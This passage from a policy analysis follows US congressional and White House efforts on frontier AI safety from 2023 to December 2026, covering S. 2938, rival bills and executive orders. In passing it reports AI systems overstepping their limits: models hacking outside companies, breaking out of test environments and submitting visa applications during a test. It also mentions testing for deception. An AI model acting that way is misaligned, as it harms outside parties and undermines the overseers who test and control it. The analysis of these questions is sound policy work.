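Hawley would lose something by replacing Blumenthal with Durbin or Murphy, though. Blumenthal has written more AI proposals with him than either of them has, and two senators who have already negotiated several bills can probably write the next one faster. Blumenthal also has Republican contacts of his own. Marsha Blackburn had long been his partner on the Kids Online Safety Act, which may have helped bring her in as a cosponsor of S. 2938.

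### Courts, the president and China

Hawley and Blumenthal still disagreed about courts and agencies at Hawley's hearing on 30 September 2026. Roll Call reported that Hawley compared AI agents to any other product and argued that if a recklessly made agent shut down a bank or crashed a hospital's emergency room, "the people who made it" should be responsible. Blumenthal urged support for the testing programme in S. 2938.

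The testing Blumenthal preferred could help the lawsuits Hawley preferred, since a test report might show that a company knew about a danger and released its model anyway. But as drafted, S. 2938 would do little to help those lawsuits, because its tests would be classified and an injured person might never be able to use the results in court.

They are furthest apart on Trump. Blumenthal led about 200 Democratic members of Congress in a 2017 lawsuit that accused Trump of unlawfully accepting payments from foreign governments. Hawley led the objections in the Senate to Trump's 2020 defeat, and he sides with the president 98 per cent of the time, according to one vote tracker that Kuttner cited. Yet S. 2938 would give control of AI testing to the Energy Secretary, who answers to the president. That is a considerable concession for Blumenthal, while Hawley could present it to Republicans as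 giving the administration more power.

The senators differ less over China. Both supported the framework's export controls, but Hawley wants a more complete separation from China. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to ban imports and exports of AI technology between the United States and China, which fits his long opposition to free trade.

Unlike other Republicans, Hawley doesn't treat competition with China as a reason to leave American companies alone. At the September hearing, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both stressed the need to keep up with China. In his 2025 speech, Hawley had listed defeating China and saving the world among the industry's grand claims about what AI would do.

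## How the proposals stopped in Congress

Blumenthal and Hawley never turned their 2023 framework into a bill. Their 2025 bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and it was still there in December 2026.

### A framework without a bill

Blumenthal had hoped to have detailed legislation by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley missed that date and never published a bill to create the licence or the oversight body. No opponent could have stopped them from introducing one, so they may have struggled to agree on its contents. A bill would have had to specify when the regulator could refuse a licence, and Hawley was much less enthusiastic about regulators than Blumenthal was.

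Blumenthal and Hawley may also have seen little point in finishing a bill that the Senate's leaders weren't ready to consider. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had his own plans for AI. He held nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023 with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, held the day after Blumenthal's September hearing. Hawley refused to attend, complaining that Schumer had invited the biggest technology companies to advise the Senate behind closed doors.

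Schumer's group published a "roadmap" for AI policy in May 2024. The roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI innovation. It did not recommend licensing and left most of the rules to the Senate's committees.

Dick Durbin's Judiciary Committee could still have taken up a licensing bill. But the framework needed the majority leader's support to get floor time, and after the roadmap that support was unlikely. Fewer than eight months of that Congress remained, with an election during that time.

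In April 2024 two Republicans, Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, published an outline of a rival framework with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent. It dealt only with extreme risks from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. It proposed requiring a licence before release for the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The senators left open which agency should run the scheme, but the Energy Department was one of their options.

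Romney's group accepted licensing, the most controversial part of the framework, but dropped facial recognition, children's safety and most of the rest. This was closer to the recommendations in the best-known academic case for licensing. At least two more Republicans would therefore consider a licence, but they wrote their own plan instead of joining Hawley's. The threshold and the Energy Department reappear in S. 2938. There is no evidence that Hawley and Blumenthal took them from Romney's outline, and President Biden's executive order had already used the same threshold.

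In December 2024, Romney and his partners introduced a bill to create an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. The Congress ended about two weeks later, so the bill had no chance of passing.

A milder bill on AI innovation and accountability, written by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, got further, clearing committee in the same Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). It also lapsed in January 2025, even though Thune was about to become majority leader. A finished text would have given Blumenthal and Hawley something to negotiate over, but the experience of these two groups suggests that it would not have been enough to get a law passed.

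### Sent to the wrong committee

The 2025 bill, S. 2938, did have a full text, but the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee because it is mainly about technology. Neither sponsor is a member of that committee, so they had no influence over it. Both sit on the Judiciary Committee, which received the GUARD Act and their training data bill.

Little has happened to the bill in committee. In June 2026, nine months after the referral, Legisletter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* still listed the referral as the latest action. It showed no floor debate and no House version among the related bills. By late September, the committee's chair had ruled out any action on AI safety before the November election.

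The bill had two cosponsors, Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn. Of the committee's 28 members, only Blackburn had signed on. When she did so in March 2026, Chemical Facility Security News wrote that her position as a subcommittee chair might give the bill enough influence to be considered, but that industry opposition might stop it. A subcommittee chair can lobby for a bill but cannot put it on the full committee's agenda.

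According to Legisletter, 14 of the committee's Republicans had not cosponsored the bill, which means that none of its 13 Democrats had either. Blaming the Republican chair can obscure this lack of Democratic support. Any Democrat on the committee could have cosponsored the bill without giving anything up, and a dozen cosponsors would have made it harder to ignore. Some of those Democrats were working on their own AI bills, and others may have disliked giving the bill's responsibilities to President Trump's Energy Secretary.

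### What Ted Cruz wanted instead

The committee's chair was Ted Cruz, who had blocked the pair's Section 230 bill on the Senate floor in 2023, complaining that the committee had not examined it. As chair, he could have had the committee examine S. 2938, but he had different plans for AI policy.

Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act 19 days before Hawley introduced S. 2938. It would let an AI company ask the government to waive or modify a federal rule that was holding back its product. The company would have to explain the risks and how it would manage them. Waivers would last two years and could be renewed. Cruz assumed that outdated rules were the more urgent problem, while Hawley and Blumenthal assumed that the government knew too little about what the models could do. Their complaint about "a hands-off approach to AI" was probably aimed partly at Cruz.

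Cruz argues mainly from the history of the internet. In the 1990s the United States regulated it lightly while Europe was more cautious, and American companies came to dominate the industry. He wants to repeat that success with AI. The comparison has some force, because rules written for early websites might well have prevented services that people now rely on. But American companies also had far more venture capital and a huge domestic market, so light regulation was not the only reason they succeeded. The risks also differ, since an early website could not break into another company's network on its own.

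Cruz has supported AI rules when the harm was specific. He and Klobuchar wrote the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. It became law in May 2025. Stan reported that Cruz cancelled a committee markup on AI in summer 2026, saying he wanted to focus on child safety first. His record is consistent with his 2023 statement to Hawley that he was open to lawsuits in focused cases.

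By September 2026 he was also willing to regulate frontier models. He wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Rozen (2026) described their discussions in the Reuters report *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers would have a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could also block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

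The power to block a model would go further than anything in S. 2938, which doesn't let the Energy Secretary refuse a release because of test results. So strictness alone can't explain why Cruz disliked the pair's bill, at least by that point. He may have objected to giving the testing to the Energy Department, which answers mainly to a different committee. His own committee oversees the Commerce Department, including its AI testers. Committee chairs rarely like to give up authority, though Cruz has not given this as his reason.

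### The push for a vote in September 2026

Congress had its best opportunity yet to pass an AI safety law in September 2026. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and companies had since disclosed more cases of AI agents hacking into outside systems. Then several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence.

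Blumenthal and Hawley then asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, writing that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do to the country's computer systems, according to Solender. They were trying to get around the committee, because the majority leader can bring a bill to the floor without a committee vote. But he seldom has a reason to offend a committee chair from his own party.

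Thune had a reason not to in this case, because he was negotiating the rival bill with Cruz and Klobuchar. For a few days that bill seemed close. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week.

It did not happen, and by the middle of the month the leaders sounded doubtful. Thune said they would see "if it gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote, citing a lack of time and other priorities. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their weekly policy lunch had not covered AI regulation in any depth, although the warnings had been in the news for days.

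The proposals' prospects were even worse in the House. Speaker Mike Johnson said of the AI companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate", and signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess. A Senate vote in September could therefore only have been a first step.

Solender noted that the parties tend to cooperate during crises. In the two years after the pandemic began to ease and a mob attacked the Capitol, Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety. The AI incidents worried many lawmakers, but House and Senate leaders did not treat them as a crisis. Congress had also debated infrastructure for years before 2021, whereas the senators writing the leading AI bill still had not published a text in September 2026.

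Supporters of AI safety did not unite behind a single bill either. In their letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies did not endorse S. 2938 or any other bill by name. They had good reason to hold back, since they wanted binding safety standards and S. 2938 has none. But this left the sponsors without a public campaign for a vote.

Other senators tried smaller bills. John Kennedy, who had predicted "baby steps" in 2023, planned to ask for unanimous consent to require a "kill switch" on AI systems that the companies, not the government, would control. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that he thought an ambitious AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the *lame duck*, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

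### Two days at the end of the month

The talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stopped by 29 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that both senators had ruled out committee action before the election. Cruz said they did not yet agree on the bill, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

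According to Stan, the biggest dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. S. 2938 is clearest on this point, since it would require developers to take part in the government's own tests. The negotiators could have borrowed that provision and assigned the testing to the Commerce Department. Overriding state AI laws was another possible obstacle, because many Democrats would accept it only in return for strong federal rules.

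The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, wasn't part of the negotiations. She wanted independent testing and opposed what she called a light-touch approach. She and like-minded Democrats might therefore not have supported an agreement between Cruz and Klobuchar, which would have needed Democratic votes to reach 60 on the Senate floor.

Also on 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who had cosponsored the GUARD Act, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that two of Warner's other bills passed the Senate, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency. Hawley and Blumenthal could have tried the same procedure with S. 2938, but after Cruz's objection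 they could be fairly sure it would be blocked.

The next day Hawley held his hearing on AI agents and hacking. He held it in the subcommittee he chairs on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which had no power over S. 2938. Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for the bill.

Some testimony supported the idea behind the bill but showed its limits. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, whereas S. 2938 concentrates on release. He also wanted developers to preserve their agents' written reasoning so that others could check what the agents had done and why.

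Two weeks earlier, Hawley had presented the bill as a modest step, saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". This was a sensible way to present it to Republicans, who could support the bill without criticising the president. But it also made the bill sound less urgent, because a senator who believed that the administration was already testing the models had little reason to defy party leaders for a vote.

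### How surprising was the failure?

Nearly all bills fail. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, members introduced more than 16,000 bills, and 274 became law, or about 1.7 per cent. The true success rate is somewhat higher, because leaders often put the text of small bills into larger ones. The Senate numbers its bills in order, so S. 2938 was competing with 2,937 earlier bills, which senators had introduced in less than nine months, or about 11 a day.

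AI bills don't seem to have done much better. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. The best-known AI law from this Congress is the Take It Down Act, which covers ordinary photographs as well as AI-generated images. If members had introduced 50 bills, one law would be a success rate of 2 per cent. This figure is rough because it depends on what counts as an AI bill, and because Congress often puts AI provisions in its annual defence laws.

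S. 2938 had sponsors from both parties, one of them in the majority, and the events of 2026 drew attention to its subject. Even if these advantages made it five times as likely to pass as the average bill, which has a 1.7 per cent chance, its own chance would have been only 8.5 per cent. The low passage rate for bills is enough to explain why it is not law, without a special theory about Hawley, Blumenthal or the AI industry.

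The lack of a hearing or markup is a little more informative. Most bills get neither, but senators from both parties were publicly discussing the danger this one addressed. Cruz's priorities are the obvious explanation, since he decided what his committee would consider and preferred another bill. The sponsors also bear some of the blame, because they had won over only one member of the committee by June 2026.

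However, S. 2938 might well have stalled even with a friendly chair. The Cruz–Klobuchar draft had the support of the committee's chair and the Senate majority leader, and it did not reach a markup before the election either. The senators could not agree on testing, Speaker Johnson did not want to act, and the president had called warnings about AI a "hoax". These problems would have affected S. 2938 too. Cruz's opposition can explain why the Senate did not start with this bill, but it does not fully explain why Congress passed no frontier AI law.

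Blumenthal and Hawley never turned their framework into a bill, most likely because they preferred a broad outline they both supported to a detailed licensing law that might have divided them. The low success rate of bills doesn't explain this, since introducing one takes little effort and Blumenthal had set himself a deadline.

### The Democratic majority

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and will take control in January 2027. They argue that AI's rapid growth demands action, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Days after the election, Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that newly elected Democrats were already preparing a series of bills.

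Congress now seems very unlikely to pass S. 2938 before it lapses on 3 January. The sponsors can reintroduce it, but they would lose what little progress it has made and would have to ask Blackburn and any other supporters to sign on again.

The proposals would also face much stronger competition. By early December lawmakers had published three detailed bills on frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December. In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revised her FRONTIER Act.

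| Proposal | Regulator | Who tests the models | Power over a release | Sponsors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 framework | New independent body | The developer, with audits by the regulator | A licence, on unstated grounds | One Democrat, one Republican |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | The government, with outside assessors where feasible | None based on test results | Two Republicans, one Democrat |
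| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent organisations | The government must approve each advanced model | One Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal standards | One Democrat |

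A developer that complied with S. 2938 could still release a model that explained how to make a nerve agent. The MONITOR Act would let the government refuse to approve such a model. Under the SAFE AI Act, the model would presumably fail the safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government intervene, but because it has no binding standard, the company might have more room to argue that the danger was acceptable.

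The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licence that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, but it would rely on independent testers instead of the regulator's own audits. It is also clearer about when a company would need a licence. Hashim and colleagues called the Act a "full-on licensing regime".

The SAFE AI Act is closer to S. 2938, because government employees would test the models themselves. It would also fill two of S. 2938's main gaps by having evaluators test models before companies use them internally, and by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Hugging Face might have been able to sue OpenAI under such a law. The draft goes well beyond both of the pair's proposals by letting the government limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development.

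The bill's timetable is a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. S. 2938 has the opposite problem, because its duties would begin before the testing programme existed.

All three bills gave the role to the Commerce Department rather than the Energy Department. Trahan had explained this choice at an event in September, saying she wanted AI safety handled "out in the open where the public can see it" rather than buried in "the national security apparatus". That is a fair criticism of S. 2938, whose tests would be classified, but some tests, such as those on nuclear weapons, would have to stay secret in any department.

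The original version of the FRONTIER Act, from summer 2026, also dealt better with small companies. Like S. 2938, it covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it required only transparency and incident reports from the small ones. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, explains that the heavier duties applied to developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Those developers would have to register, publish a safety plan and pay for an independent audit every year. A start-up that exceeded the computing threshold once would have had much less to do than under S. 2938.

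That version also had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California, who had not joined the revised bill by early December. The SAFE AI Act was therefore the only one of the three with support from both parties, though only one Republican backed it. Hawley and Blumenthal had found two Republican sponsors for a weaker bill.

### Did the pair influence these bills?

Blumenthal and Hawley's influence on the three bills is not documented, despite the similarities. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, none of the three sponsors mentioned S. 2938 or the framework. Beyer cited recent AI incidents and warnings from experts, and Jacobs referred to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies.

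In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, many of them in his state. He called placing independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. Hashim and colleagues traced his bill's approval requirement to a more recent model, the Trump administration's practice of controlling releases without a statute. That seems more plausible than direct influence from a 500-word outline published three years earlier.

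The clearest sign of the two senators' influence is that the draft AI bill by Blackburn, their cosponsor, includes an Energy Department programme nearly identical to theirs. They may also have helped make licensing and compulsory testing respectable subjects in Congress, though the AI companies' own warnings and the attacks of 2026 helped too.

### If the sponsors try again

A new version of S. 2938 would probably go to the Commerce Committee again, and Cantwell would be the natural choice to chair the committee. That should help the bill, since she has called for independent testing. But she published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, and chairs usually start with their own ideas. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI to House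 leaders, which could give such bills another route in the House.

If Democrats regained the Senate majority, Blumenthal could take over as lead sponsor. Hawley would matter more for his Republican contacts than for his control of a subcommittee. Any contested bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and the new bills have few Republican supporters, so Hawley could be more useful cosponsoring one of them than writing a fourth.

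## The White House, the industry and competition with China

Seven weeks after Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, President Biden imposed some rules on AI companies without waiting for Congress. Donald Trump cancelled them, opposed new ones for more than a year, and then set up a voluntary review system. By December 2026, supporters of S. 2938 had to explain what the bill would add to that system.

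### Biden's order and its repeal

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make developers report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. The reports had to cover the training, who owned the model's weights, how the developer protected them from theft, and how the model had done in the developer's own red-team tests. Developers did not need permission to train or release a model, so the order was closer to the registration requirement described in the text of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework than to the licensing mentioned in its heading.

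The order probably eased the pressure on Congress somewhat, since developers would have to tell the government about the largest models. But it lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He could not have revoked a statute that way, which is one of the better arguments for S. 2938. The senators introduced that bill eight months later. It would again require developers to share information, and it would add government tests.

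Trump released an AI Action Plan in July 2025. Three executive orders accompanied it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. They required federal agencies to buy only language models that were accurate and ideologically neutral, sped up the building of data centres, and promoted exports of American AI. The plan also proposed that government experts evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in voluntary partnership with developers.

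### Thirty days instead of ninety

The administration's approach began to change in May 2026. The government announced that it would get early access to new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. The agreements were renegotiated versions of ones that the Biden administration had reached.

The White House was also drafting an executive order, partly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. An early version would have given the government 90 days to examine a new model. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Trump rejected that version hours before a planned signing ceremony. He said the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't "want to do anything that's gonna get in the way".

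Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, reportedly led the opposition to the draft. He called the reduction to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. He presumably meant that they already spend several weeks testing a finished model.

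Trump signed the shorter version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the full text, which sets out a review in four steps:

1. The government builds a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying and code-breaking service, decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model".
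2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as infrastructure operators can fix their weaknesses early.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although many news reports described them as a wait before public release. The public could therefore wait longer. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could offer a week or no time at all.

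The order rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing, but the scheme is not entirely voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the NSA assigns the label using a test that companies can neither see nor contest. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote. The order attaches no penalty to the label, though a company with the label that refused a review might reasonably worry about what the government would do next.

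The order covers models based on their hacking ability rather than their training compute, so it could include small distilled models that S. 2938 would miss. But its view of danger is much narrower, since a model that was good at biology but poor at hacking would not be labeled. The order also calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders when developers share their models, while S. 2938 has no such rules.

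Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service was more cautious in July. It warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It suggested that Congress consider whether to require testing before release. This is the central idea of S. 2938, which the briefing did not discuss.

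Officials had until 1 August to work out the framework's details. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would come in the next day to discuss it, but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House did not then publish the framework, so senators had no public text to compare with their bills when considering whether a law was still necessary.

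### The September accord

In mid-September, as AI companies' own staff warned of catastrophe, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Roll Call reported. On 29 September, he signed a safety accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, but not those of Microsoft or Amazon.

The accord has four layers, as Mascellino explained in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Companies should monitor their frontier models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as people intend, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

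The accord imposes no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding. When reporters asked why they should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

He also signed an executive order that day requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. This makes the wording of S. 2938 confusing, because the bill uses "artificial superintelligence" for a future system that might escape human control, while the new official term also covers ordinary AI such as a shop's chatbot.

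### What the SI Force wants by 31 December

According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. About a week later, after an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, the task force made its first demand, that companies report rogue behaviour by their AI and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

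The group held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use risks, and the control of models (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The group did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

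The six companies agreed to the accord's first dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists three commitments for 31 December. Each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

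The companies must hire their auditors within about four weeks of the announcement, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every December target before anyone outside it had examined any of its models.

### How close this comes to the 2025 bill

| | S. 2938 | June order | September accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a company refuse? | No, it would face a fine of at least $1 million a day | Yes, but it cannot refuse the label | Yes |
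| Which models? | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those above a classified level of hacking ability | The signatories' frontier models |
| Who does the checking? | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | The NSA and other agencies | The company, then an auditor it hires |
| Which dangers? | Loss of control, scheming, weapons, infrastructure, jobs and civil liberties | Mainly hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, and poor alignment |
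| Who gets the results? | The developer and Congress | The government, and developers "as appropriate" | A committee of the company's board |
| Can the government block a release because of the results? | No | No | No |

The June order comes closest to the bill, because government experts would examine a model before its release. The two might feel quite similar to a company that cooperates fully. The accord resembles the bill less, but it applies while a company is training a model, a stage that S. 2938 mostly leaves out. The task force also demands incident reports, a part of the 2023 framework that the senators dropped from their bill.

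S. 2938 would mainly make participation mandatory and require a report to Congress. How much the mandate would add depends on how voluntary the present system is. The administration had already made Anthropic suspend access to its most powerful models in June, so a company that turned down the SI Force would be taking a risk. But that pressure comes from the president's willingness to use export controls, and it could disappear as quickly as Biden's order did.

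The auditors are the weakest part of the accord. AI companies choose and pay them, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Listed companies also choose and pay their auditors, but since 2002 a separate oversight board has inspected those auditors' work and been able to punish them for doing it badly. Clayton knows that system well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the board. The accord has no equivalent board for AI auditors.

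The accord was bad for the bill's chances in 2026 because Republicans who disliked regulation could cite it as action on AI. Speaker Mike Johnson left the White House meeting praising the industry's "robust internal controls" and did not commit to any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

The accord does, however, make a law easier to defend on policy grounds. Six of the industry's most important companies have now accepted that outsiders should check their frontier models, so they can hardly argue that such checks would ruin them. The accord itself says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". On the Senate floor that day, Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, questioned whether companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves when they could maximise their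 share price instead.

Schatz was speaking in support of Mark Warner's bill, which Ted Cruz blocked. It would have set up a safety board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards, and required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have had 30 days to report safety incidents, or 72 hours for imminent threats to national security. Hawley published an article in The Washington Post the same day calling for mandatory testing before deployment, so he evidently did not think the accord had made his bill unnecessary.

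### What the companies asked for

The companies' support for regulation has changed with the political climate. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate to require licences for AI. In March 2025, OpenAI suggested to the new administration that companies that voluntarily shared their models with the government should get protection from state AI laws. Two months later, at a hearing that Cruz chaired, Altman said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

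Altman could say that circumstances had changed, as China's DeepSeek had released a strong and cheap model in January 2025. But licensing, which had looked likely to appeal to the government in 2023, also looked unlikely to appeal to the one in 2025, and his position shifted the same way. This doesn't show that he was insincere either time, but it should make senators wary of treating a company's endorsement as lasting support.

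Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic increased their lobbying in Washington. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent far more, $24 million in 2024, although it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. The disclosures do not break down spending by proposal, so they cannot show that lobbying stopped the framework.

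In August 2025, a super PAC called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favors a single, light set of national rules, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI safeguards.

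The AI industry is therefore divided, and some of its money supports regulation. But the side that wanted fewer rules started with about five times as much money as Anthropic gave. This spending could plausibly influence even senators who are never targeted by attack advertisements. A member of the Commerce Committee could see what had happened to Bores and decide against cosponsoring S. 2938, though nobody has documented such an effect for this bill.

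The public positions changed again in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Trump was baffled and asked, in a post that Solender reported, when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

A simple explanation is that each company fears moving slowly while its rivals do not, and a law would bind all of them. The more cynical explanation is regulatory capture, which critics had raised against Altman's request for licences. It fits less well this time because a slowdown would directly hurt the leading companies. However, Brockman signed the voluntary accord for OpenAI that same month, and the accord does nothing to slow any company down.

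When companies backed a particular bill, they chose one other than Blumenthal and Hawley's. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the most supportive of the Commerce Committee talks. The draft from those talks was stricter than S. 2938, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan reported. The industry had wanted that for years.

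### The fear of losing to China

Johnson, Cruz and Trump all argue that the United States could lose its lead over China if it regulates AI. The full argument is that advanced AI will give large military and economic advantages to whoever has it first, and that the American lead is short enough for a few months to matter. American law binds American companies but not Chinese ones, so a delay would hold back only the American companies. On this view, the world would then get the same dangerous technology slightly later, from a government that cares less about safety and freedom. Cruz makes this last point when he calls the race ideological as well as economic.

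Competition with China is a serious argument against a long pause by one country, and Johnson made it in September when he said "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its edge. But neither of the senators' proposals was a moratorium. A licensing requirement for developing models could have become one if the regulator had refused to issue any licences. S. 2938 gives the government no such power, and developers could keep training during the tests.

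Delays from testing do not add up, because a company can work on its next model while the government examines the last one. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and each one spends 30 days in testing. The first model comes out 30 days late, and so does the fourth. The company loses a month of sales on each model, but it falls behind a Chinese rival by only one month in total.

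The calculation depends on the tests taking 30 days, but S. 2938 sets no time limit for them. If each took six months, the models would be badly out of date when they reached customers. Read literally, the bill's ban on deployment would also stop a developer from offering a new model to the armed forces before it had complied. Supporters who want to answer the China argument should fix both problems, which would not be hard.

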